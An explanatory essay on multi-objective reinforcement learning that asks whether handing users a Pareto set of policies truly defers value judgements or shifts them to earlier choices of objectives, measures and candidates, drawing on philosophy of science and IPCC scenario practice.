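# Does Returning a Pareto Set Defer Value Judgements or Only Relocate Them?

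## What a Pareto set is and what it means to complete a value ordering

Multi-objective decision making deals with choices in which several goals matter and no option is best for all of them. A truck should arrive early, use little energy and avoid hitting anyone. A medical treatment should cure the patient without causing side effects. The builder of an AI system for such a task can decide in advance how much each goal counts and train the system accordingly. Alternatively, the builder can produce a range of candidate behaviours, discard each one for which another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, and let a person choose from the rest. The remaining candidates are called the Pareto set, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

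In this arrangement, somebody chooses the goals, decides how to score them and lists the candidates before the person making the final choice is involved. So although she appears to make the value judgement and the machine only the calculations, some of that judgement may already have been made. Working out how much is still hers requires a little mathematics and careful use of the word "defer".

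### A delivery robot with five policies

The developer of a robot that carries parcels along city pavements wants it to be fast and safe for the people it passes. Speed and safety are the objectives, and the number that represents each one is a measure. A policy is a complete rule for how the robot acts, including how it crosses junctions and how far it stays from pushchairs. The developer has five policies. Their scores are invented, and higher is better in both columns.

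| Policy | Speed | Safety | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | yes |
| B | 8 | 5 | yes |
| C | 4 | 6 | yes |
| D | 6 | 4 | no: B is better on both |
| E | 1 | 10 | yes |

Policy B beats D on speed (8 against 6) and on safety (5 against 4). If a person cares only about speed and safety and always wants more of each, she has no reason to pick D over B, however she weighs the two. This relation is called Pareto dominance. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) define one policy as dominating another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one.

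The five policies make ten pairs, and dominance ranks only one of them, B over D. A is faster than B but less safe, C is safer than B but slower, and each of the other seven pairs also has one faster policy and one safer policy. The Pareto set is therefore A, B, C and E, the policies that no other policy on the list dominates. Their scores, (10,1), (8,5), (4,6) and (1,10), form the Pareto front. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between policies and scores, but Roijers and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves.

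Striking out D requires only the assumption that more of one objective, with the others unchanged, is always better, which Roijers and colleagues call "quite a minimal constraint". Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, add that the front, once learned, "does not depend on the preferences of the decision maker". This is true of the person who picks from the table, since the same four policies remain if she changes her mind about speed. But the preferences of the people who drew up the table can affect the front, through either column or through the choice of rows.

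### From rewards to scores

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns a policy that collects a high total reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with a vector, a list with one entry per objective. Suppose the robot's reward has one entry for metres covered and one for near misses, counted as negative. If the robot covers two metres in a step and nearly clips a pedestrian, its reward is (2, −1).

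These step-by-step vectors add up to the policy's value vector, which is its expected total on each objective. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it by a sum which, written out term by term, is

$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

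Here π is the policy, **r** is the reward vector at each step, and 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a run has two steps with rewards (3, 0) and (2, −1), and γ is 0.9, its total is (3 + 1.8, 0 − 0.9), or (4.8, −0.9). Averaging such totals over many runs and rescaling the result for convenience gives one row of a table like the robot's.

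A more realistic example comes from trucking. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a driving policy in a motorway simulator with three reward entries. The first is the revenue from reaching the destination minus the cost of any collision, the second is the cost of the driver's time, and the third is the cost of energy. All three are sums of money, but the training keeps them separate.

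Choosing a policy from a table of value vectors requires a utility function, a rule that turns a policy's scores on all objectives into one number for a given person. The simplest is a weighted sum. A person who weights speed and safety at 0.5 each scores B at 6.5, A and E at 5.5, and C and D at 5. With 0.7 of the weight on speed, A comes first at 7.3, followed by B at 7.1. With 0.7 on safety, E comes first, also at 7.3.

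A developer who fixes the utility function before training can train a single policy. If the function is a weighted sum, this is easy, because applying the weights to every reward vector turns the task back into an ordinary problem with one reward per step. Other utility functions can make training much harder. A developer who leaves the utility function out trains several policies, or one network that takes the weights as an input. Pathare and colleagues trained a network of this kind, so an operator can change driving styles without retraining.

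Some researchers see no need to leave the formula out. They follow the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. Roijers and colleagues reply with cases in which nobody can supply the formula in time. In one, a city plans its public transport to reduce both travel time and pollution, and the cost of pollution depends on permits whose price changes daily. The city can compute a set of plans in advance and use each day's price to choose among them. In another, a new train line would spoil a fine view, and the members of a committee can neither put a number on the loss nor agree about it, so they have to look at the alternatives and pick one. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient who would struggle to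 say beforehand exactly how much chance of a cure she would give up for milder side effects.

Roijers and colleagues nevertheless hold that even a committee applies a utility function when it chooses, though the application may be "implicit and hidden". Whether they are right depends on what a person must have in mind to make a choice.

### Incomplete orderings and their completions

An ordering of options is complete if, for any two of them, it ranks one above the other or ranks them equal. Every utility function gives a complete ordering, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Dominance gives an incomplete ordering. It ranks B above D, but it doesn't rank A against E, even as equals.

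That is different from a tie, in which any improvement to A would put it ahead of E. If A's speed rose from 10 to 11, or even to 100, dominance still would not rank A against E, because E's safety score is nine points higher.

Such gaps can always be filled. Edward Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved the theorem that now carries his name. Andrikopoulos (2009), in *Szpilrajn-type theorems in economics*, states it for orderings that are transitive (if X is above Y and Y above Z, then X is above Z) and never rank two options above each other. Any such ordering extends to a complete one that has the same properties, keeps every existing ranking and adds the missing ones. Value completion is this process of adding rankings until every pair has one.

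For a short list, someone can complete the ordering one pair at a time by ranking an unranked pair, adding any rankings that transitivity then requires, and repeating until every pair is ranked. B is already above D, so if she decides that D is better than A, B must also go above A. If she decides instead that A is better than B, A must also go above D.

The incomplete ordering doesn't determine which way she should decide. Andrikopoulos proves that for every unranked pair X and Y, some completion puts X above Y and another puts Y above X. There are 120 strict rankings of the five policies, and half of them place B above D, the one pair that dominance ranks, so dominance has sixty completions without ties. All sixty agree that B is above D and on nothing else. This is an instance of a general result by Dushnik and Miller, which Andrikopoulos extends: an incomplete ordering consists of exactly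 the pairwise rankings that all its completions share.

In the robot's case, two completions are enough to recover the dominance ordering. Ranking the policies by speed alone gives A, B, D, C, E, and ranking them by safety alone gives E, C, B, D, A. B and D are the only pair in the same order on both lists. One policy dominates another here when someone who cared only about speed and someone who cared only about safety would both rank it higher.

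A weighting of speed against safety also completes the ordering, with ties at a few exact weights. Weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety rank the policies A, B, D, C, E. D comes ahead of C and E even though they are in the Pareto set and D is not. This is possible because a policy is excluded when at least one other policy is better for everybody, even if some policies in the set are not. As the weight on speed goes from 0 to 1, the ranking changes at eight points, so weighted sums produce nine of the sixty possible strict rankings. A person who agrees to state her values as weights therefore rules out the other 51 before she chooses any weights.

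The robot's user needs much less than a completion to choose a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who must choose among five objects and knows which one she prefers to the rest. She need not rank the other four. If the robot's user picks B because she thinks it best, she has placed B above A, C and E, and twenty-four of the sixty completions remain possible. Her pick is consistent with all twenty-four and is no evidence that she holds any of them, which seems a good reason to doubt that a hidden utility function lies behind every choice.

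Gaps in a person's ranking also have different causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates gaps that can close in only one way, typically because the person has a view but has not yet worked it out, from gaps that could close in several ways, with nothing to determine which. It adds a third kind, which do not close because the advantages on each side cannot be weighed on a common scale. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. The difference matters when a user receives a Pareto set. A user with a settled but unexamined view can find her answer by looking at the four policies. If she forms her view only while looking at them, the selection may influence it.

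### Three meanings of "defer"

When a developer hands over A, B, C and E and says she has deferred the value judgement, she could mean any of three things.

She could mean that the choice comes later. The transport planner with the pollution permits is a pure case of this. The plans are ready, and when the price arrives in the morning, arithmetic selects one without anybody new exercising judgement. A developer who trains the robot's policies on Monday and picks B herself on Friday has also put off the choice.

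She could mean that somebody else makes the value judgement, which can happen quite early. Suppose she asks a hospital for its weights before any training begins and trains only the policy those weights favour. The hospital has then made the judgement without her producing a Pareto set.

Or she could mean that the judgement is not yet constrained, in that no earlier step has ruled out an answer the chooser might have wanted. Letting another person choose later does not guarantee this. If the developer drops C and E because they make the robot look slow, then invites the hospital to decide between A and B, the hospital makes the final choice freely. But the safest policy still available scores 5 for safety, and the developer had one that scored 10.

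The last meaning matters most morally and is the hardest to check, because hardly anyone who watches a user make a selection sees the options that never reached her. So the question is how much of the value judgement a returned Pareto set leaves open, and who decided the rest.

Any choice that somebody makes before the set reaches the person who selects from it is an upstream choice. Hayes and colleagues describe a design procedure that contains several of them. The designer collects what is known about the user's utility, decides which types of policy to allow (whether the robot may act at random, for instance), works out from those two what kind of set to compute, picks an algorithm, and designs the method by which the user selects. The objectives are already in place when this begins, although Hayes and colleagues also allow for a later review that can add one that was missing. With the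 objectives and their measures put first, and with the reminder that real projects loop back, the upstream choices run roughly as follows:

1. Which objectives count. The robot's table has speed and safety in it, and neither noise nor the price of a delivery.
2. How to measure each objective, including its unit, its scale and how to average it over time and chance.
3. What to assume about the preferences of the people who will choose, for example that weighted sums capture them. A set that contains a best policy for every preference of the assumed kind is a coverage set.
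4. Which policies to compute, and which of those to show.
5. Who gets to select, and which policy runs as the default if nobody does.

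## The view that returning a Pareto set defers the value choice

Researchers who favour returning a Pareto set claim that a developer can leave the trade-off among objectives entirely to the user, because the policies the developer discards are ones that no user would have ranked first. They do not deny that somebody must first choose the objectives and train the policies. Reymond and colleagues argue that, because the front does not change with the user's preferences, the user can review every policy on it, learn the consequences of each, and pick one.

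The mathematical part of this claim is easy to prove, but the evidence for the practical part, which is about how people make decisions, is mixed.

### The proof

Once the objectives, their measures and a finite list of candidate policies are fixed, the Pareto set contains every policy that a user would rank first, provided her utility rises whenever one score rises and no other score falls.

To see why, let P be a policy on the list with the highest utility for her. One exists because the list is finite. If P were outside the Pareto set, some policy Q on the list would dominate it. Q would then have higher utility for her than P, which contradicts the choice of P.

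The robot's developer discards only D and can therefore offer the same four policies to a courier firm in a hurry and to a hospital.

The argument also does not need the hidden utility function that Roijers and colleagues attribute to every chooser. Suppose a user cannot rank some pairs of policies but always prefers a policy to any that it dominates. If she prefers nothing on the list to policy P, then nothing on the list dominates P, so P is in the Pareto set.

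Roijers and colleagues extend the result to people who are indifferent to some improvements. Someone who cares only about getting a safety score of at least 4 is equally happy with B, C, D and E. D is missing from the Pareto set, but B suits her just as well. In general, she can swap a missing favourite for a policy that dominates it without losing any utility. If that policy is missing too, she can swap again, and on a finite list she must eventually reach a policy in the Pareto set.

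The developer cannot safely discard anything more on this assumption alone, except duplicates with identical scores. For any policy P in the Pareto set, with score $p_i$ on objective $i$, imagine a user who values a policy with scores $v_i$ at

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \min_i\,(v_i - p_i) + \varepsilon \sum_i (v_i - p_i)$$

where ε is a small positive number. Her utility rises with every objective, and P itself gets 0. Any policy with different scores falls short of P somewhere, or it would dominate P, so its first term is negative. If ε is small enough, its total is negative too, and P comes first. With C as P and ε at 0.01, B gets −0.97 and the others get less. Roijers and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a theorem by Perny and Weng about a similar formula, the Tchebycheff function. A more recognisable customer for C is someone who insists on a safety score of at least 6 and then wants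 as much speed as she can get.

So the Pareto set is a conclusion drawn from premises about users. Roijers and colleagues contrast this "utility-based approach" with an "axiomatic" one, in which the Pareto front is simply assumed to be the answer. With the utility-based approach, a developer can check the premises and compute a different set if they are wrong. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, say the main benefit of returning the set is that it allows adaptation to a user's changing preferences while assuming very little about them. They add that the set can be prohibitively large to compute.

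### Choosing after seeing the consequences

Roijers and colleagues also argue that stating weights in advance can be much harder than choosing from a set of actual alternatives, because it means weighing hypothetical trade-offs. Decision analysts normally present the alternatives before they ask for preferences. Roijers and colleagues concede that a planner can usually find some number. She could, for example, use the fall in nearby house prices to value the view that the train line would spoil. But requiring such numbers makes people express their preferences in a way that may be unnatural to them.

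Weights are also a poor guide to results. With the robot's scores, any weight on speed from 0.45 to 0.65 selects B. A weight of 0.7 selects A, and the safety score drops from 5 to 1, which nobody could foresee from the weights alone. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power system, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output. They also compare two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first team trained a controller on a single reward and got acceptable results. The second team tried several utility functions and found some policies that were better than those the first team had reported.

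A stored set saves retraining if people change their minds. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest. Recommendation systems typically rank items by a weighted sum of predicted outcomes, and finding new weights by experiment can take weeks or months. The Pinterest system learns how each of 49 weight settings is likely to affect two outcomes, saves and views of related images. Staff can then change how much one outcome counts against the other by adjusting a single number between 0 and 1, without retraining. Zhou and colleagues tried a range of values for this number, estimated the results from logged traffic, removed the dominated policies and offered the rest to decision makers. In live tests the system raised successful sessions, a core measure of engagement,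 by 0.13%.

This is good evidence that an organisation can put off a trade-off until after training. It is much weaker evidence about the values of the people served, because company staff chose according to business priorities and both objectives were forms of engagement.

### Keeping the trade-off out of the engineering

Hayes and colleagues say that without a Pareto set, engineers typically assign rewards and penalties by hand, train the system, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. An engineer who does this for a reservoir is guessing both how the government would trade flood risk against irrigation and how the numbers will affect the dam gates. Hayes and colleagues object that this is "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers."

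Radiotherapy has a similar division of labour. Planners called dosimetrists usually turn a physician's prescription into a detailed plan, balancing the dose to the tumour against the dose to nearby organs. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, argue that physicians should make those trade-offs because they are trained to weigh the clinical consequences. They gave physicians a Pareto surface of precomputed plans for each of 22 past patients, with sliders for moving along it, then compared the physicians' plans with those dosimetrists had made for the same patients, also with multi-objective software.

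The physicians' and dosimetrist's plans were of similar quality but reflected different priorities. The physicians' prostate plans spared more of the bladder and rectum from high doses, and their brain tumour plans allowed a higher peak dose to the brainstem. Two weeks later the physicians compared the plans without knowing which were theirs. They preferred the dosimetrist's plan for twelve patients and their own for five, and had no preference for the other five. The difference was not statistically significant, and a second physician, who rated only the prostate plans, tended to prefer the physician-made ones.

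The pilot study supports the claim that the person at the sliders makes a real judgement, although the planning templates and software version also differed between the two groups. The physicians did not appear happier with trade-offs they had made themselves, but a study of 22 patients could easily miss a modest benefit. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, a study of head and neck cancer, reports that sliders let the oncologist take a more active role, but that whether individual patients get better decisions "remains to be seen".

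Separate scores also help people see what they disagree about. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has just smashed a vase, and an owner who asks what would have happened if it had swerved. If the robot has a single objective, she learns that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. If it has separate objectives, she learns that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. She may then disagree with the robot about fact, because she thinks it overestimated the risk to the dog, or about value, because she accepts the estimate but thinks the risk was worth taking.

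A sceptic can reply that the robot must still combine the scores before it acts, so it still has a single objective, only a more complicated one. One reader made this objection in a comment on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's essay *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. But the same reader said that keeping the scores separate lets a person inspect each one and change the rule for combining them while the system is running, which even a complicated single objective does not allow.

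### More than one person's values

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the argument to pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that respect people's differing values. A developer can give each value its own objective, train a set of policies, and let users select among them at run time. When a new user arrives or an existing one changes her mind, the system can switch policies immediately. For very large models, for which training a whole set may be impractical, they cite a method by Rame and colleagues that fine-tunes one copy of the model per objective and blends the copies' parameters to match the user's preferred trade-off.

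A single policy is harder to choose when it must serve many people at once. Vamplew and colleagues say that the objectives must then include everything any stakeholder considers relevant, and that the selection must reflect everyone's interests. They doubt that a formula written in advance could reflect those interests, since it might well represent average preferences and neglect minority views. The stakeholders could instead vote on the policies in a Pareto set, but voting takes time and has known weaknesses. The Pareto set gives the group its options but does not settle how the group should choose among them.

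*LEMUR* (2026) takes a similar approach to systems that learn from several people's feedback. It keeps a separate learned reward model for each person's objective, rather than merging them into a consensus beforehand as a simpler method would, and then looks for an explicit compromise. The number of objectives is an obstacle for all such schemes. Vamplew and colleagues note that most existing algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most research uses two to four. A system built on Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten.

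### Changing the selection after training

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose that the agent select a policy from the set and keep revising its selection based on the user's reactions. The agent first learns policies meant to cover the range of preferences people might have. It starts with the one it predicts will suit the user, which for a new user may be a universal default. After running that policy, it observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sound, estimates which objectives the policy served badly, and switches to another policy in the set. The policies stay fixed, so Harland and colleagues do not count the switch as learning.

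They suggest this rule, among others, for turning a reaction into a change of weights:

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,\left(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}\right) - \tau_i$$

Δᵢ is the change in the weight on objective i. The bracket compares the score the user got with an ideal one. ζ̂ is her reaction, taken here as negative when she is displeased. αᵢ is a scaling factor and τᵢ is a threshold.

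Suppose the delivery robot assumes weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety, so it is running A. A user flinches, which the robot records as −1. Let the ideal score be 10 on both objectives, and α and τ both be 0.05. Speed is already at its ideal, so its weight falls by 0.05. Safety is nine points short, so its weight rises by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The new weights, 0.75 and 0.60, give B a total of 9.0 and A 8.1, so the robot switches to B. Harland and colleagues also describe a gentler method, in which the agent moves to the next policy along the front in the direction of the change. Users may find this steadier, but large corrections take longer.

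The scheme explicitly assumes that a model can detect from the available signals that something is wrong and attribute it to the right cause, and that the system can use the model's output to find a policy in the set that suits the user better. The first assumption looks especially demanding, since a user who flinches may be reacting to a passing lorry rather than to the agent. Harland and colleagues propose the framework but do not test it experimentally. They acknowledge that the agent has to behave badly before it can improve, that switching policies may not repair the harm, and that each correction lags one step behind because it is based on the previous interaction.

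This keeps the trade-off open for longer than a single selection would, because the trade-off can change after every run. But the agent now makes the selection instead of the user, based on its interpretation of her face and voice.

### What the proof takes for granted

The practical arguments rely on the proof that the user's favourite policy is among those she receives. This result holds only under certain conditions, and critics question each of them.

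- The objectives cover everything she cares about. If she also wants a quiet robot and D is the quietest, she may rank D first even though B is faster and safer.
- The measures capture those objectives, and the scores are accurate. The robot's scores are averages over many runs, which may be no use to someone who cares about the worst run.
- The list of candidates is fixed and finite. An infinite list may contain no best policy, and on a finite one P is only the best of the policies listed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) accordingly defines Pareto optimality relative to a given space of policies. In its experiments on language models, a single model steered by prompts produced a front comparable to one from a larger space with separate policies for different preferences, but another restriction on the candidates might cost more.
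- More of each objective is always better for her. Roijers and colleagues note that if a developer drops this assumption and puts nothing in its place, she cannot discard any policy at all.
- The whole set reaches her, and she can find her favourite in it. The proof establishes only that the policy is there. In radiotherapy, *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that physicians' use of the Pareto surface varied appreciably with experience, and that those with little experience found the decision demanding.

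## The view that the value choice is only moved to earlier and less visible steps

Critics who say that the value choice is only moved can accept that proof, but they object to what it takes as given, because choosing the objectives, measures and candidates may depend on values as much as choosing a trade-off does. Those earlier choices may also be harder to notice. If the robot's developer had put a weight of 0.7 on speed, a hospital could have objected to that weight, but it may never learn about a policy that she decided not to train.

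### What a Pareto set repairs

Optimisation means searching a set of possible decisions for the one that does best by a stated goal, usually within stated limits. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find value-laden choices at four stages of this process: modelling the problem, measuring its quantities, computing an answer and applying it. They worry that people neglect these choices because an optimised decision looks objective and complete, though they don't think the choices are always harmful.

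One complaint is that modellers who merge several goals into a single objective usually have to judge how much each goal counts. A Pareto set answers this complaint because modellers can compute it without making that judgement.

A modeller can treat a value as something to maximise or as a constraint that every decision must satisfy. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives nobody a reason to do better than the minimum. For example, a property company that must include some rent-stabilised flats will tend to include as few as the rule allows. Similarly, a private bus company that maximises profit subject to a minimum level of access may serve poor districts very differently from a public agency that maximises access within a budget, even though both care about access and money.

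With a Pareto set, nobody has to decide in advance which value is the goal and which is the limit. The fastest robot with a safety score of at least 5 is B, the safest with a speed of at least 4 is C, and both are in the set. If a constrained problem has a single best answer, that answer is always in the set, because any policy that dominated it would also meet the limit and do at least as well on the goal. But the user can choose the goal and the limit only from values that have their own column. If the developer builds in a top speed and never varies it, the user cannot trade it against anything.

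The other upstream choices remain. Each row below pairs an example from Laufer and colleagues with an invented one for the robot.

| Stage | Their example | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | A transit authority decides on carpool lanes first and tolls second, though each affects the other | All five policies use the pavement, and nobody considered the cycle lane |
| Measurement | A haulier assumes that a truck's fuel use per mile never changes | A near miss with a toddler counts the same as one with an adult |
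| Computing | A solver returns a nearly optimal answer, and nobody reports how far from optimal it could be | Training stops before it finds a policy that would dominate C |
| Application | Software repeatedly sends police to places with recorded crime, which amplifies any bias in the records | Pedestrians start to avoid the robot's route, so the old safety scores no longer apply |

None of this appears in the final table of scores. Laufer and colleagues note that nobody can tell from an optimisation model alone whether its designer left out a value carelessly or deliberately. Likewise, a user who sees only columns for speed and safety cannot tell whether the developer forgot about noise or left it out on purpose.

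A defender of deferral can reply that all this happens before the method begins, so it is not an objection to the method. Philosophers of science have faced the same reply.

### The dispute over scientific advice

A familiar argument that science depends on values is that scientists must choose which problems to study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found this argument weak, because an opponent can say that the choice comes before the science. He argued instead that accepting a hypothesis, which is part of the scientific procedure itself, requires a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be far surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch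 of belt buckles is free of defects.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, concluded instead that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, but should report probabilities and let others decide how to act. His reason was that one hypothesis can have many uses. Someone might rely on the hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" when inoculating children or pet monkeys, and a mistake would be much worse in the first case.

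Jeffrey's rule for acting on a probability is to choose the action with the higher expected utility. Suppose that using a good vaccine brings a gain of $g$, using a bad one brings a loss of $\ell$, and not using it brings neither. If $p$ is the probability that it is good, using it is worthwhile when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

If the loss from giving monkeys an unsafe batch is 9 times the gain from giving them a safe one, the probability that the batch is safe must exceed 0.9 to justify using it. If the loss for children is 999 times the gain, the probability must exceed 0.999. A scientist who must call a batch with a probability of 0.99 either safe or unsafe will mislead one of the two buyers. If she reports the probability instead, each buyer can make the right decision. A developer who returns a Pareto set follows much the same advice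 by reporting the scores and leaving each user to weigh them.

Rudner had already answered Jeffrey's proposal. Anyone who reports a probability of 0.99, he argued, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and the same question about error arises again. Brown, a critic of the value-free ideal, calls this the downstream regress in the survey *For Values in Science*. Scientists could attach a probability to that probability, and another to that one, without ever reaching certainty, though Brown concedes that less may be at stake with each step. Scientists also have to choose among estimation methods that give different probabilities. Jeffrey did not regard his proposal as fully satisfactory.

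Gregor Betz (2013) defended another form of deferral, which Brown calls the hedging response. On this approach, scientists assert only claims qualified carefully enough to avoid the risk of error. Instead of saying that a policy will cut emissions by 30%, they might say that it will probably cut them by between 10% and 50%. Brown replies that hedging makes a claim more certain but less informative. How much information to give up depends on what people need it for, which is partly a question of values.

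Joyce Havstad and Brown (2017) objected that the final report is too late to start deferring value judgements. By then scientists have made a long series of uncertain choices about data, models and methods, each of which could affect other people. These choices are too many and too complicated to hand over. Scientists who claim to defer therefore adopt what Havstad and Brown call a "posture of neutrality" while offering a narrow and greatly simplified set of options.

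Other critics have tried to repair Rudner's argument. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner's critics about the original version, but argues that scientists who advise policymakers must still make value judgements for practical reasons. According to Brown, Heather Douglas (2000) argues that scientists have the same moral duties as everyone else, so they ought to consider the harm that their mistakes could foreseeably cause.

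### From probabilities to policies

When the robot's developer strikes D from the list, she accepts the hypothesis that B is both faster and safer than D. Her trials might still leave a 10% chance that D is safer. Dropping D wrongly would hide it from a user who would have wanted it, while keeping it unnecessarily would give users one more policy to read about. Whether 10% is low enough depends on how much worse the first mistake is than the second, so Rudner's argument applies even to judgements of dominance.

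She could hedge by giving every score a margin of error. If each true score is within half a point of the figure in the table, B still dominates D, because B's safety is at least 4.5 and D's is at most 4.5. With a margin of a whole point, B could be as low as 4 and D as high as 5, so D has to go back on the list. A wide enough margin would bring back every policy she had discarded. She would then not exclude anything wrongly, but her users would get little help in choosing.

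The downstream regress seems less damaging here because the developer can run more trials until the remaining error in B's average score is too small for any user to care about. But she cannot learn from more simulator trials whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones, so she has to judge whether the simulator is good enough.

Douglas's argument matters more for responsibility than for the mathematics. If a hospital picks B because of its safety score of 5, and the true score turns out to be 2, the developer is still responsible for the wrong score, even though the hospital made the trade-off.

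Jeffrey's advice applies only partly here, because he could take the options for granted. His vaccine already existed, and the buyers knew what they might do with it. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, complains that philosophers have concentrated on errors and probabilities, although scientists who advise governments also frame problems and propose policies. He organises these roles with a decision table, which sets the available actions against the possible states of the world. Jeffrey's scientist supplies the probabilities of the states, while the robot's developer also supplies the list of actions. A user cannot choose an action that is missing from that list, whatever her utility function.

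Havstad and Brown's objection applies equally to upstream choices. Suppose the developer made only twenty of these choices, each between two alternatives, and wanted to defer them all. She would have to prepare 1,048,576 Pareto sets, one for each combination. The user would also need a method for choosing among them, which someone would have to design. So the developer can leave some upstream choices to the user but has to make most of them herself.

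### Climate pathways without a recommendation

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has tried to defer value choices on a much larger scale. It describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Its Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change, assesses future emissions scenarios without recommending one.

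This collection is not literally a Pareto set, since nobody removes the dominated scenarios. According to *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026), the models behind the assessments calculate the cheapest way of meeting a given climate target or policy. But as with a Pareto set, experts prepare options and describe their consequences, and others choose.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who helped lead the working group from 2008 to 2015, and his colleague Kowarsch set out the reasoning in *Cartography of policy paths* (2015). They compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The researchers chart several routes, each with its own goals, policies and side effects, and the policymakers decide where to go.

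Edenhofer and Kowarsch do not claim to separate facts from values, although Brown lists their model alongside those of Jeffrey and Betz. They say that neutral recommendations are impossible, even about the means to an agreed end. One of their reasons is that means have side effects. A government might set out to limit warming to 2°C cheaply and find that the best plan relies on growing crops for energy, which could threaten food supplies. It might then add food security to its goals, or even reconsider the 2°C limit. If Edenhofer and Kowarsch are right, a user who has seen a Pareto set should be able to ask for another with different objectives.

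They also accept that researchers cannot explore every route and recognise the danger in that, quoting the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". They propose that researchers involve policymakers and other affected groups in selecting the routes, cover the main political disagreements, and publish the important assumptions. They think such transparency is necessary but does not make research neutral.

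El Skaf (2025), in *Post-Growth and the Lack of Diversity in the Scenario Framework*, argues that one option, a future without continued economic growth, was missing before anyone selected anything. Most of the scenarios in the IPCC's latest full assessment start from five standard stories about how the world might develop this century. In all five, the world economy keeps growing until 2100. Researchers turn each story into figures for population, education, urbanisation and gross domestic product (GDP). They feed these into models of the economy, energy, land use and climate, first without new climate policies and then with policies that meet a particular target.

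The modellers could in principle find that a climate policy stops growth, but they generally require results to stay consistent with the original story, so growth is an input. In one group of scenarios El Skaf cites, climate policy costs between nothing and 8.8% of GDP in 2100. An economy that grew by 2% a year would be 4.9 times as large after eighty years, and an 8.8% loss would still leave it 4.4 times as large.

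With growth fixed, the models can meet strict targets only by removing large amounts of carbon from the air, cutting emissions quickly while the economy expands, or both. Some researchers doubt that either will work well enough, and propose that rich countries stop pursuing growth and protect people's well-being in other ways, such as sharing out income and work differently. The assessment's database held 1,202 scenarios, but the IPCC's report acknowledges that very few of those submitted had a shrinking economy. The IPCC later chose a handful of scenarios as illustrations, and even a perfectly fair selection could not have made up for the near absence of this option from the database.

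One way of modelling the missing option also drops an assumption behind dominance, that more consumption is always better if emissions stay the same. El Skaf describes a study in which Li and colleagues (2023) took one of the five stories and let GDP depart from its prescribed path. They also replaced a utility function that always rises with consumption by one that peaks and then falls. GDP shrank in some of their results. Someone with the second kind of utility function might prefer a scenario with less consumption and the same emissions, so a developer who discarded every dominated scenario might discard the one that person likes best.

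Nappo's account helps to explain how the gap arose. Working Group III collects scenarios from research teams around the world without any overall design. It checks that each one covers some basic quantities and agrees with past observations, but it doesn't limit how many can come from one model. Its authors therefore don't have to decide whose scenarios to assess or which questions deserve study, which helps them stay neutral. But the collection then depends on what modelling teams happen to submit, and Nappo finds that it lacks variety and serves some users better than others. By declining to choose, the authors left the range of options to the teams and their funders, none of whom had the job of making it fair.

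El Skaf has strong evidence that the standard stories assume growth, but it is less clear that values explain why. He openly campaigns for research on life without growth, and he grants that part of the problem is technical, since existing models represent past and present societies best and even sympathetic researchers struggle to model a very different one. Still, leaving out futures without growth falls short of what Edenhofer and Kowarsch asked for. In 2015 they already listed the end of growth among the competing ideas in climate policy, and they wanted assessments to reflect the ideas with wide support.

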